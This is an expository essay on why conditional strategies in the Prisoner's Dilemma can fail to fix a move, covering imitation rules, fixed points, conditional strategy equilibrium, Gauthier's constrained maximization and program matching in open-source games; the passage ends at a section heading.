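# Why conditional strategies can fail to determine a move, and how program matching avoids the failure

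## The Prisoner's Dilemma and strategies that depend on the other player

A conditional strategy is a rule that makes one player's move depend on the other player's move, the rule he follows, or the program that plays for him. Game theorists and philosophers study such rules chiefly because a player who cooperates only with cooperators seems able to share the gains of working together without being exploited by cheats. But a conditional rule yields no move until it has an input from the other side. If the other side's rule is also conditional, the two rules may not determine a move for either player.

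Suppose two people are thinking of going for a walk. One says "I will if you will", and the other answers "I will if you will". Both keep their word whether they both go or both stay at home, so their statements don't determine which they will do.

In *How To Share An Intention*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (1997) says that the second speaker has answered badly. "I will if you will" already expresses a will to go, subject to one condition, and the proper reply is "Then I will", which meets the condition and settles the matter. But Velleman does see a puzzle here. If the first speaker intends to go provided that the second intends likewise, then what she intends depends on what would count as a like intention in him, which depends in turn on what she intends. Rachar (2023), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, answers a related objection from the philosopher Abraham Roth. Suppose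 that her intention exists only if his does, and his only if hers does. Then she intends to walk if she intends to walk, and whether she is going remains open. Rachar grants the point for conditions on *having* an intention. But a person can already have the intention to walk-if-the-other-intends-likewise, and two intentions of that kind can satisfy each other's conditions. This reply relies on making the condition about the partner's intention, which exists before anyone sets out, rather than the partner's walking, which does not.

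Velleman remarks that the same puzzle arises in discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it matters more because each player gains by betraying the other, while the walkers may both be glad of the company.

### The game and the case for defection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence for possessing firearms. Staying silent counts as cooperating, since it helps the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory because of its possible use in nuclear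 strategy. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison sentences.

The story matters less than how the players rank the four outcomes. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) represents this ranking with the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0. Row's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | Column cooperates (C) | Column defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates (C)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
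| **Row defects (D)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have traditional names: the temptation T = 3 for defecting alone, the reward R = 2 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. Any game with T > R > P > S in these positions is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row is one unit better off defecting whatever Column does, so game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. Column can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 if both had cooperated. To reason this way, Row needs to know only her own payoffs. She does not have to believe that Column is rational, or even know what Column wants.

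A second argument relies on the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies such that neither player can get more by changing only his or her own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A player who switches from it to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. From mutual cooperation, either player can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting, and where only one player cooperates, that player can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting. Howard notes that this result still holds if the players can randomise. He adds a third argument, based on caution, that defection guarantees at least 1, while cooperation may bring 0.

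Howard thinks the dominance argument is the most powerful of the three, and it is the one that conditional strategies threaten. It compares Row's payoffs within a column of the table, holding Column's move fixed, which is reasonable if Column's move does not depend on Row's. But if Column will do whatever Row does, the two cells with unequal payoffs are ruled out. Row then gets 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she should cooperate. The dominance argument's arithmetic is still correct, but Row can't use it to choose her move because Column's move now depends on hers.

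### Four conditional moves

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, define a conditional strategy as a function from the other players' actions to one's own. In a game with two players and two moves, such a function gives one move for when the other player cooperates and one for when the other defects, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible functions. The literature has a symbol for each.

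| Conditional move | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cu**, always cooperate | C | C |
| **Du**, always defect | D | D |
| **I**, imitate | C | D |
| **O**, do the opposite | D | C |

Cu and Du are conditional only in a formal sense, since each gives the same answer whatever the other player does. They represent the ordinary moves in the larger list. I is "I will if you will" with the unspoken half, "and I won't if you won't," added. Bastianello and Ismail introduce their definition with such a pair of sentences about going on vacation. O is an odd way to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it cooperates with exactly those players who defect, but the list would be incomplete without it.

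The prisoners in the story can do none of this, because each sits in a separate cell and has to decide before learning the other's decision. A prisoner who resolves to imitate her accomplice can't apply her rule without knowing his move. She can guess what he will do and act on that, but then her move depends on her guess, and if she guesses wrong she has not imitated him. This is why a strategy in the ordinary simultaneous game is just a move, C or D, and why the payoff table has no row for "imitate".

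Tit for Tat, the best-known strategy that imitates its opponent, won the tournaments Robert Axelrod held in the early 1980s for programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the move its opponent made in the previous round. It does not solve the problem in a game played only once, because there is no earlier round to copy.

Two changes to the game can make conditional moves possible. One is to have the players move in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a car buyer who has paid the agreed price while the seller still holds the title, and a firm whose only competitor has just cut its prices. Game theorists call this kind of game an *extended game*. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and so can use any of the four rules in the table. The first player still has no move to respond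 to.

The other change is to assume *transparency*, a term due to the philosopher David Gauthier. Others can see a fully transparent player's intentions completely. People aren't fully transparent, but they often predict one another well enough to count as at least "translucent", and a company or government that has to deliberate in public may be more transparent than a person. Unlike an order of moves, transparency allows both players to use conditional strategies at once. It also gives them more to condition on, because a player who can see that her opponent is an imitator can have a special rule for imitators. However, some pairs of rules are then consistent with no outcome, or with several.

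Row can also abandon her intention after Column has seen it. If Column cooperates because he sees that Row intends to imitate him, Row gets 2 by following through and 3 by defecting at the last moment, so it is unclear why Column should rely on her intention. One answer is to treat the strategy as a fixed procedure that defines the player, rather than as an intention the player forms during the game. Whoever designs the player then makes the choice before play begins.

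Thomas Schelling wrote in 1956 that a bargainer may need to commit himself to a conditional choice, in a passage that Bastianello and Ismail quote. Nigel Howard, whose *Paradoxes of Rationality* appeared in 1971, was probably the first to systematically study strategies that respond to other strategies. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the central concern of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is whether it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards those with the same disposition. In 1988, J. V. Howard replaced the players with computer programs and asked how they might play the game once. In *Artificial Morality*, Peter Danielson built what his publisher calls "moral robots" and set them against amoral competitors in a tournament of games.

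### Programs that take programs as input

Transparency becomes exact when the players are programs instead of people, because one program can take another's text as input. A program is a finite string of characters, and a program can take any such string as input. Compilers, for example, take other programs as input. This isn't circular, because a program can receive a text without running it. A program that counts the letters in another program carries out none of the other program's instructions. In J. V. Howard's imaginary tournament, each program gets its opponent's program as data. Howard credits the underlying idea to Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes an entire text, so anyone who knows the code can recover the text from the number.

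Game theorists now call this an open-source game or program game. In the definition given in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of large language models in games of this kind, each player submits a program that takes the source code of the opponent's program and returns an action. For two players with programs π₁ and π₂, the moves are

a₁ = π₁(text of π₂) and a₂ = π₂(text of π₁),

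and the payoff table does the rest. Neither program moves first. Both texts are complete before either program starts, so supplying the inputs creates no circle.

A program's move then depends on how it uses the text it receives. It may ignore the text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) assumes that every action has an admissible program that plays it whatever the input; in the Prisoner's Dilemma, these constant programs are the counterparts of Cu and Du. A program may also search the text for some feature, compare it with a text of its own, or run it to determine the opponent's move. Running the text is the most natural idea, but it can go on forever if the opponent does the same.

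J. V. Howard's programs cannot identify individual opponents or detect whether they have met one before. They can recognise only an opponent's type, and two players are of the same type when they have the same program. Reputation and revenge therefore play no part, and any cooperation has to come from the texts of the programs.

### What a test can be about

Conditional strategies differ in what they test. The imitator tests the other player's *move*, cooperating if Column cooperates. Row therefore has to know what Column does in the current game, which is easy if Column has already moved or always makes the same move.

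A player can instead test the other's *rule*. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return for cooperation and defect otherwise; in every other case it defects. Of the four conditional moves, it therefore cooperates only with I. It defects against Cu, which would cooperate anyway, against Du, which never would, and against O, which cooperates only in return for defection. A strategy of this sort specifies a move against each of four possible opponents, whereas the imitator responded to two possible moves, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies. Reciprocal cooperation is one of these sixteen and is not among the original four, so when two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither one's table of responses includes the other. Whether Column would return cooperation depends on how his rule responds to Row's rule, and that depends on how Row's rule responds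 to his.

Finally, Row's program can test the *text* of Column's program and cooperate if it matches its own, character for character. This is narrower than testing for the same rule, because two programs that differ by a single blank space fail the test even if they behave identically against every opponent. But the test always gives a result, because Row's program can compare the texts without knowing what either program will do, and the comparison ends once it reaches the end of the text.

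Conditional strategies that test the other player's move or rule can fail to determine a move when both players use them, because each test may depend on the result of the other. If one player plays Cu or Du, the other can respond to a fixed move and the problem doesn't arise. Program matching, which J. V. Howard and Danielson proposed, avoids the problem by testing the text of the other player's program, which is fixed before either player responds. Velleman calls this a "syntactic solution" and thinks it fails for people, because they can mean different things by the same words.

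## Simultaneous play: rules that fit no outcome or several

Row's conditional strategy is a function f that takes Column's move c and returns a move for Row, f(c). Column's is a function g that takes Row's move r and returns a move for Column, g(r). A pair of moves (r, c) is a *consistent outcome* if both players have done what their rules require:

r = f(c) and c = g(r).

Mathematicians call such a pair a *fixed point*, because applying the two rules to it gives the same pair back.

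One can find the consistent outcomes by checking each of the four cells of the payoff table. Suppose Row imitates (I) and Column always defects (Du). Mutual cooperation breaks Column's rule, which requires defection. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row has not imitated Column. If Row defects and Column cooperates, both have broken their rules. Mutual defection fits both rules, so it is the only consistent outcome. The next table gives the result for all sixteen pairs, with Row's move first.

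| Row's rule | Column: Cu | Column: Du | Column: I | Column: O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cu**, always cooperate | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| **Du**, always defect | DC | DD | DD | DC |
| **I**, imitate | CC | DD | CC or DD | none |
| **O**, do the opposite | DC | CD | none | CD or DC |

Twelve of the pairs include at least one unconditional player, and each of these has exactly one consistent outcome. The four pairs in the bottom right corner do not. Two imitators have two consistent outcomes, and so do two players who each do the opposite of the other. An imitator paired with an opposite-player has none.

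If Row is unconditional, her move r is fixed and Column's rule gives a single reply, g(r), so exactly one outcome fits both rules. *Fixed point theorems for Boolean networks expressed in terms of forbidden subnetworks* (Richard, 2013) states the general result, which François Robert proved in 1980. A Boolean network is a set of components, such as genes, that are each on or off and whose next states depend on one another. An arrow runs from one component to another whenever the second depends on the first. If the arrows never form a closed loop, the network has exactly one fixed point. Two players can form only one loop, from Row to Column and back, and an unconditional player breaks it. With three players, one unconditional player may not be enough. If the third always cooperates while the first imitates the second and the second does the opposite of the first, no outcome fits all three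 rules.

When both players' moves do depend on each other, the result depends on how many of them play O. One can check this by guessing a move for Row, working out Column's response, and then working out Row's response to that. Two imitators leave the guess unchanged, and so do two opposite-players, because they reverse it twice. In both cases, either move for Row fits the rules. An imitator and an opposite-player reverse the guess once, so whichever move one guesses for Row, the rules require the other. The same count works for longer loops, such as ten people in a circle who each respond only to the person on their left. Ruet (2015) reports in *Negative local feedbacks in Boolean networks* that a network consisting of a single loop has two fixed points if the number of reversals is even and none if it is odd.

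### Contradiction and indeterminacy

An imitator and an opposite-player have *contradictory* rules, because at least one of them breaks a rule whatever happens. The rules of two imitators, like the promises of the two walkers, are only *indeterminate*. The players can follow them in two ways, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing else in the game settles which. Something outside the rules, such as a convention or a coin toss, could settle it without anyone breaking a rule. This can't help a contradictory pair, because no outcome satisfies both rules.

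Logicians have found both defects in sentences about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives a conversation in which Max says that Agnes' claim is true and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. If Max is right, then Agnes is right, so Max is wrong. If Max is wrong, then Agnes is wrong, so Max is right. If making a true claim stands for cooperating, Max imitates Agnes and Agnes does the opposite of Max. If Agnes had instead said that Max's claim was true, they could both be right or both be wrong, like two imitators. The one-sentence version is the "truth-teller", which says only that it is itself true and can consistently be called true or false.

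However, a loop need not cause either defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) gives three sentences that refer to one another and still have exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. In the equivalent game, the first player cooperates if at least one of the other two does, the second imitates the first, and the third does the opposite of the first. If the first player defects, the third cooperates, so the first player's rule requires it to cooperate instead. If the first cooperates, the second cooperates and the third defects, which fits all three rules. With only two players and two moves each, a loop always causes one of the defects, because the only rules that depend on the other player's move are I and O.

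Richard also gives a theorem showing that, when each player has two moves, the rules can fit no outcome only if some loop among the players contains an odd number of reversals, and can fit several only if some loop contains an even number, which may be zero. If no player ever responded to more cooperation with less, at least one outcome would therefore always fit, but several still could, as happens with two imitators.

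Players who adjust their moves one at a time may never reach a consistent outcome. Suppose Row imitates, Column does the opposite, and both are cooperating. Column switches to defection, Row follows, Column switches back, and Row follows again. They have now passed through all four cells of the table and are back where they began, so the cycle repeats forever. Two imitators who start with one cooperating and one defecting do stop after a single adjustment, but whether they end in mutual cooperation or mutual defection depends on who adjusts first. If both adjust at once, they exchange moves forever. Programs that work out their moves by running each other can similarly keep computing without end.

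### An equilibrium in conditional strategies

Nigel Howard avoided the problematic pairs of conditional strategies by arranging games in a strict hierarchy, and Adam Kalai and co-authors avoided them with specially designed commitment devices. Bastianello and Ismail instead allow every pair and specify what the players get when a pair fails to determine a single outcome.

In their vacation example, the first player imitates the second, while the second goes only if the first stays at home, so no outcome fits both rules. If the second player imitates as well, going together and staying at home are both consistent with the rules. Bastianello and Ismail first describe this case as a failure too, but they then allow the players to settle on one consistent outcome if it is at least as good for every player as each of the others. They call a pair of strategies with such an outcome an *agreement*,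 and any other pair a *disagreement*. A pair with only one consistent outcome is therefore an agreement. Two imitators agree to go on vacation if both would rather go together than stay at home. This is a Pareto rule, which chooses between outcomes only where no player would object.

If the players agree on an outcome, they get its payoffs, and if they disagree, each gets 0, with payoffs scaled so that none in the game is below 0. Bastianello and Ismail compare this with John Nash's model of bargaining, in which the parties get a fixed payoff if they fail to make a deal. A *conditional strategy equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of conditional strategies.

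In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sixteen pairs now pay as follows, Row first.

| Row's rule | Column: Cu | Column: Du | Column: I | Column: O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cu** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Du** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **I** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **O** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two imitators could both cooperate or both defect. Both players prefer the 2 they each get from cooperating to the 1 they each get from defecting, so they agree on mutual cooperation. Two opposite-players must choose between an outcome that gives 3 to Row and 0 to Column and one that gives the reverse. Each prefers the outcome that gives them 3, so they disagree and get nothing.

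The pair of imitators is an equilibrium. Against an imitator, Row gets 2 by imitating, 2 by always cooperating, 1 by always defecting and 0 by doing the opposite, so she has no reason to switch. The only other equilibrium among the sixteen pairs is the original one, in which both players always defect. There is some reason to expect the imitators' equilibrium instead. Imitating never does worse than always cooperating, and does better against a defector. Always defecting never does worse than doing the opposite, and usually does better. If both players therefore discard always cooperating and doing the opposite, each has to choose between imitating and always defecting. Both strategies get 1 against a defector, but against an imitator, imitating gets 2 and always defecting gets 1. This argument is weaker than the argument for defection in the original game, because many of the comparisons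 are ties.

Bastianello and Ismail's first theorem is that every game with finitely many players and moves has a conditional strategy equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The ordinary version of a game may have no such equilibrium. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins show the same face and the second wins if they differ, so the loser always wishes he had shown the other face. For two players, the proof has the first player make a best response to each move of the second, and has the second make the fixed move that is best for him given those responses. In matching pennies, this means that the first player copies the second, who always shows, for example, heads. The second player loses, but no other rule would do better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to either move is to defect, so this construction leads only to mutual defection, and the existence of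 an equilibrium is no reason to expect cooperation.

Their second theorem does bear on cooperation. It is a folk theorem, game theorists' name for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. By this theorem, an outcome of a two-player game can result from a conditional strategy equilibrium if and only if it gives each player at least their *maximin* payoff, the most that player can guarantee whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the maximin payoff is 1, which defection guarantees.

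To support such an outcome, each player does his part if the other does hers, and otherwise makes the move that is worst for her given what she has done. If the target is mutual cooperation, a player who sees cooperation cooperates. If he sees defection, he can leave the defector with 3 by cooperating or with 1 by defecting, so he defects. The proof's strategy for mutual cooperation is therefore exactly strategy I. A player who abandons her part either causes a disagreement, which gives her 0, or is punished by the other player. If she is punished, she gets at most her maximin payoff, which is no more than she would have got by keeping to the target.

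For the other direction, suppose an equilibrium gave Row less than 1. She could switch to defecting unconditionally. When one player's move is unconditional, exactly one outcome is consistent, so Column could not cause a disagreement, and Row would get at least 1. The theorem thus rules out the two outcomes in which one player cooperates alone and gets 0, leaving only mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

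### What the Pareto rule and the penalty assume

Two imitators cooperate only because of the Pareto rule. If their meeting counted as a disagreement, as O against O does, Row would get 0 by imitating an imitator and 2 by always cooperating, so she would switch to Cu. But then Column could get 3 by defecting. The only equilibrium left would be mutual defection. Yet neither player's strategy, "I will if you will, and I won't if you won't", includes the Pareto rule or refers to what either player prefers. The players must also share an understanding that when their strategies allow more than one outcome, they will take the one that is better for both.

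This is a modest requirement in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The rule helps less when two consistent outcomes are equally good. Suppose two drivers each resolve to keep to whichever side the other keeps to, and neither cares which side that is. They could both drive on the left or both drive on the right. Each outcome is at least as good for both drivers as the other, so by the letter of the definition they agree, and their payoffs are well defined, but they still don't know which side to drive on.

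The penalty for disagreement is also a problem because no pair of moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma pays 0 to both players; one gets 0 only if the other gets 3. If an imitator and an opposite-player each get nothing, they have not played the original game, and somebody outside it must have withheld their payoffs. Bastianello and Ismail suggest that the players might submit their strategies to a computer or a trusted third party. They add that the players could do without a third party if they had a common understanding of how to settle a disagreement, such as by tossing a coin.

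They work out a version of the coin toss near the end of the paper. If a pair of strategies has several consistent outcomes and no agreement, each player gets the average payoff over those outcomes. If it has none, each gets the average over every outcome that fits at least one player's rule. This version treats indeterminacy and contradiction differently, whereas the penalty of 0 treated them the same. With our payoffs, O against O gives each player the average of 3 and 0, which is 1.5. When I meets O, each of the four outcomes fits one rule or the other, and the average of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is also 1.5. Two imitators still get 2 by the Pareto rule, and neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium in this game without the harsh penalty.

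With averaging, the equilibrium in matching pennies is a pair of rules that contradict each other. The player who wants the coins to match does best to copy the other's move, and the player who wants them to differ does best to play the opposite of the other's move. No outcome fits both rules, so a lottery decides how the coins fall. Each player gets the average payoff of half a win, and neither can do better by changing his rule.

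A lottery over moves also needs someone to enforce it. When two opposite-players toss a coin, the loser has to cooperate while the winner defects. The loser gets 0, but could get 1 by ignoring the coin and defecting too. An agreement also needs enforcing, because an imitator still gains by breaking her word. The average payoffs can at least come from playing the original game, whereas a payoff of 0 to both players cannot. But in either version the players have to hand over control of their moves, and anyone who can hold them to their strategies could also hold them to a simple promise to cooperate. The advantage of conditional strategies over such a promise is that each player can commit herself alone, without first finding out whether the other will do the same.

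### Four or more players

In a two-player game, every player gets at least her maximin payoff in equilibrium. This guarantee does not hold with four or more players, and Bastianello and Ismail observe that every outcome can then be an equilibrium if disagreement brings the worst payoff in the game.

Four players can be divided into two pairs, with any outcome, however bad, as their target. Each player does her part in the target if the other three do theirs. Otherwise, one player in each pair copies her partner, and the other does the opposite of what her partner does. Neither pair can follow both its rules at any outcome other than the target. A single player who changes her strategy may remove the contradiction in her own pair, but the other pair's contradiction remains, so she can't make any new outcome consistent. The best she can do is leave the target in place, because otherwise no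 outcome is consistent and everyone gets 0.

In a four-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, these strategies could keep one player cooperating while the other three defect. She could not escape even by deciding to defect whatever happens. In the two-player game, that decision always guaranteed a player at least 1, because it left exactly one consistent outcome. Here, two players whom she can't influence have rules that contradict each other, so she receives the penalty too. The penalty was meant to fill a gap in the model, but it now works as a threat. The equilibrium concept permits every outcome, so it can't predict which one will occur.

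Three-player games are an intermediate case. Bastianello and Ismail prove that every three-player game has a conditional strategy equilibrium that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. They start from an outcome that gives one player her highest payoff in the game, so she has no reason to deviate. They then choose the strategies so that neither of the other two players can create a different agreement alone.

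Bastianello and Ismail propose a stricter test for larger groups. In a *strong conditional equilibrium*, no group of players can change their strategies together so that every member gains. This excludes many of the bad outcomes that the paired contradictions support, because all four players could do better by changing their strategies together. But some games have no strong conditional equilibrium, and Bastianello and Ismail give an example with three players. They show that one must exist if at least two players get their highest payoffs in the game at the same outcome. Those two would never join a group that deviates from it, and they can adopt rules that contradict each other everywhere except at that outcome, so the remaining players can't create another agreement without them.

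The condition is easy to check, but it does little to support cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of the tragedy of the commons in which everyone benefits if enough people make a sacrifice, and those who benefit without making one get the highest payoff. Suppose six farmers share a pasture that survives if at least four keep their cows off it. If exactly four do, the two who go on grazing get their highest payoff, and the theorem guarantees a strong conditional equilibrium that supports this outcome. If all six hold back, nobody gets the highest payoff, so the theorem does not apply.

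### Allowing only increasing rules

Another repair restricts the strategies instead of assigning payoffs to the failures. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries pass laws promising to cut emissions on condition that others do. A country may choose any condition as long as its promise never shrinks when the others do more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this would exclude O and leave Cu, Du and I. The restriction prevents contradictions but not indeterminacy, which the mechanism resolves by binding every country to the largest set of actions compatible with all the promises. One can find this set by starting from each country's highest offer and reducing any offer whose condition is not met, until no more reductions are necessary. For two imitators, the procedure starts at mutual cooperation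 and requires no reductions.

In their own example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to ten a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut eight if the worldwide total reaches thirty. All four keep their promises if nobody cuts anything, and also if A cuts ten and the others cut eight each, for a total of thirty-four. A pair of imitators has the same two kinds of outcome, and here the mechanism selects the one with the cuts. Each parliament can act alone, without a treaty, because the obligation comes into force once enough matching laws exist.

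The largest set of actions may not be the best one. This mechanism compares only the size of the actions, not the payoffs as the Pareto rule does, so it relies on each player wanting the others to do more. Heitzig and colleagues say that, in theory, players whose preferences meet this kind of requirement should reach outcomes that no group of them could improve on by acting separately. When they tried the mechanism with learning algorithms in a simple emissions game, the results were significantly better than without negotiation, but the algorithms did not reach the predicted equilibria. The algorithms sometimes settled on larger cuts than would have been best, and the researchers devised a variant in which a later offer could also lower a country's commitment.

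This repair needs no payoff for disagreement, since the players never disagree, but it does need binding laws. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that citizens could go to court to make their own government comply, and that weakly binding laws would need monitoring and sanctions, as treaties do. In their simulations, they assumed that every country complied.

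## Dispositions defined by each other

Conditional laws need courts, and conditional strategies submitted to a third party need someone to carry them out. Thomas Hobbes thought that people in a Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate only if a state punished those who did not. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to do without an enforcer. As MacIntosh (1992) explains in *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*, Gauthier thought that rational people could adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, and then act on it without being forced.

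Gauthier called someone with this disposition a *constrained maximizer*. In his definition, which MacIntosh quotes in *Two Gauthiers?*, she is "conditionally disposed to co-operate" in ways that would bring nearly optimal and fair outcomes if everyone followed them, and she cooperates "when she may actually expect to benefit". A *straightforward maximizer* always makes the move that brings her the most, so she always defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

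MacIntosh breaks the definition into three conditions. A constrained maximizer cooperates if universal cooperation is at least as good for her as universal defection, if her share of the gains is fair, and if, given how the others are disposed, she expects more from cooperating than she would get from universal defection. Our Prisoner's Dilemma meets the first two conditions, since mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. For the third, let q be the probability Row assigns to Column cooperating. If Row cooperates, she gets 2 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 2q. This is more than the 1 she would get from mutual defection if q is more than ½, so Row cooperates if she thinks Column is more likely than not to cooperate.

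Row would still get one unit more by defecting, whatever q is. The constraint in constrained maximization is that she gives up this unit when the third condition holds.

### Why the disposition should pay

Gauthier's argument is about which disposition to adopt before the game, given that other players will see it. The table shows what Row gets with each of three dispositions.

| Row's disposition | Column always defects | Column always cooperates | Column is a constrained maximizer |
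|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose Row always defects and is considering becoming a constrained maximizer. She would gain 1 whenever she met a constrained maximizer, lose 1 whenever she met someone who always cooperates, and do equally well against defectors. If she is equally likely to meet anyone in the population, she gains on average by changing as long as constrained maximizers outnumber unconditional cooperators. MacIntosh takes Gauthier's agent to exploit unconditional cooperators, which raises the middle entry in the bottom row to 3. Row then never does worse by changing, and she gains on average if there are any other constrained maximizers.

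Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument applies only to a single chooser who enters a population of simple rule-followers. The table treats Column this way, because his disposition is already settled when Row picks hers. Franssen argues that when two rational players are both choosing, they will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. He also allows for players who can't read each other perfectly, so a constrained maximizer sometimes cooperates with a defector by accident.

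Even if the players read each other perfectly, there is a problem with the entry in the bottom right corner, where two constrained maximizers get 2 each. The case for constrained maximization depends on that payoff. If they defected against each other, they would get 1 each, and Row would gain nothing by changing her disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it is unclear how a program following Gauthier's rule would move when paired with itself, or whether it would move at all.

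### The circularity problem

Richmond Campbell raised this difficulty in a 1988 critical study of Gauthier's book. Suppose Row and Column are constrained maximizers and each recognises the other as one. Row is disposed to cooperate if Column will, and Column is disposed to cooperate if Row will. They will both cooperate if each expects the other to, but neither can tell what to expect just from recognising the other's disposition. MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Campbell with the name "the circularity problem". Viminitz (1996), in *No Place to Hide*, calls it Gauthier's coherence problem and cites Campbell and Holly Smith's essay *Deriving Morality from Rationality* (1991).

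The objection can be made exact. Let *a* stand for "Row cooperates with Column" and *b* for "Column cooperates with Row". The two dispositions then require:

Row: *a* if and only if *b*. Column: *b* if and only if *a*.

These are the same condition written in two orders, so Row learns nothing new from Column's disposition. The condition rules out the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, but it allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as with two imitators.

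Stating the dispositions in terms of expectations still doesn't determine a move. Row cooperates if she thinks Column is more likely than not to cooperate, and Column follows the same rule. They could both be sure of cooperation and cooperate, or both be sure of defection and defect, and their expectations would be correct either way. More transparency can't settle which outcome occurs, because each already knows everything about the other's disposition.

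MacIntosh states the problem more strongly. Suppose each player prefers to cooperate if and only if the other prefers to. He writes that neither then prefers it yet, and that nothing will ever trigger cooperation. This is true of players who start without the preference and wait for each other to acquire it. But the condition holds whether both players have the preference or both lack it, so it doesn't imply that they will defect.

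### Fifteen ways to be of the same kind

Gauthier's agent is supposed to cooperate with people who are *disposed* as she is, but this is still circular. Column's disposition, unlike his move, exists before the game starts, so Row could look at it, but she would have to know what to look for. It is the disposition to cooperate with those who have the disposition to cooperate with those who have the disposition to cooperate, and so on. The description never identifies anything that she could find in Column without already knowing what the disposition is.

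Suppose four agents, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, each cooperate with all and only agents of their own kind. Two agents are of the same kind if they would cooperate with exactly the same agents, and each agent counts as one of its own kind. The rule holds if all four cooperate with one another. It also holds if Ann and Bob cooperate only with each other and Cal and Dee do likewise, because Ann and Bob are then one kind and Cal and Dee are another. The rule holds for all fifteen ways of dividing the four into groups, as long as everyone cooperates inside their group and defects outside it. The table gives the total each agent gets from playing one Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other three.

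| Division | Number of ways | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 6 each |
| Three together, one alone | 4 | 5 to each of the three, 3 to the other |
| Two pairs | 3 | 4 each |
| One pair, two alone | 6 | 4 to each of the pair, 3 to each of the others |
| All alone | 1 | 3 each |

In the last row, everyone defects against everyone else, and each is the only member of its kind. Yet the rule has the same wording in all fifteen divisions. Ann can't tell whether Bob is of her kind by reading his rule, because he is of her kind in some divisions and not in others.

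A membership criterion that doesn't mention the disposition would remove the ambiguity. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal wear green hats and Dee doesn't, and all four cooperate with exactly those who wear green hats. Then only one pattern of moves is possible. However, Dee cooperates with the other three and gets nothing back, and a defector could exploit those three by buying a hat. So the criterion must also be hard for defectors to meet. A program's text can serve as such a criterion because it determines what the program does.

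### Expecting the best

One natural reply is to use Bastianello and Ismail's Pareto rule, under which Row and Column expect mutual cooperation because both prefer it. The rule also works for the four agents, because all four do best in the first of the fifteen divisions.

But the rule adds something to the disposition, as it did to the imitators' strategies. Someone who always expects other constrained maximizers to defect still meets Gauthier's definition, since she cooperates whenever she expects to benefit. If an optimist meets such a pessimist, the optimist cooperates, the pessimist defects, and the optimist gets 0. Optimists therefore need to recognise other optimists, not just other constrained maximizers. But if an optimist is defined as someone who expects cooperation from other optimists, the definition is circular again.

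The expectation might instead come from history. Viminitz reports that Gauthier and Danielson would not be surprised if selective pressure had made most of us constrained maximizers, although he adds that contractarians, who derive morality from what people would agree to, don't want to base their argument on evolution. Groups of constrained maximizers who expected cooperation would do better than groups who expected defection, so they might spread. Their members would know from the group's past what to expect of one another, but two constrained maximizers from different groups would still have no basis for an expectation.

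### A reflex, and the problem of compliance

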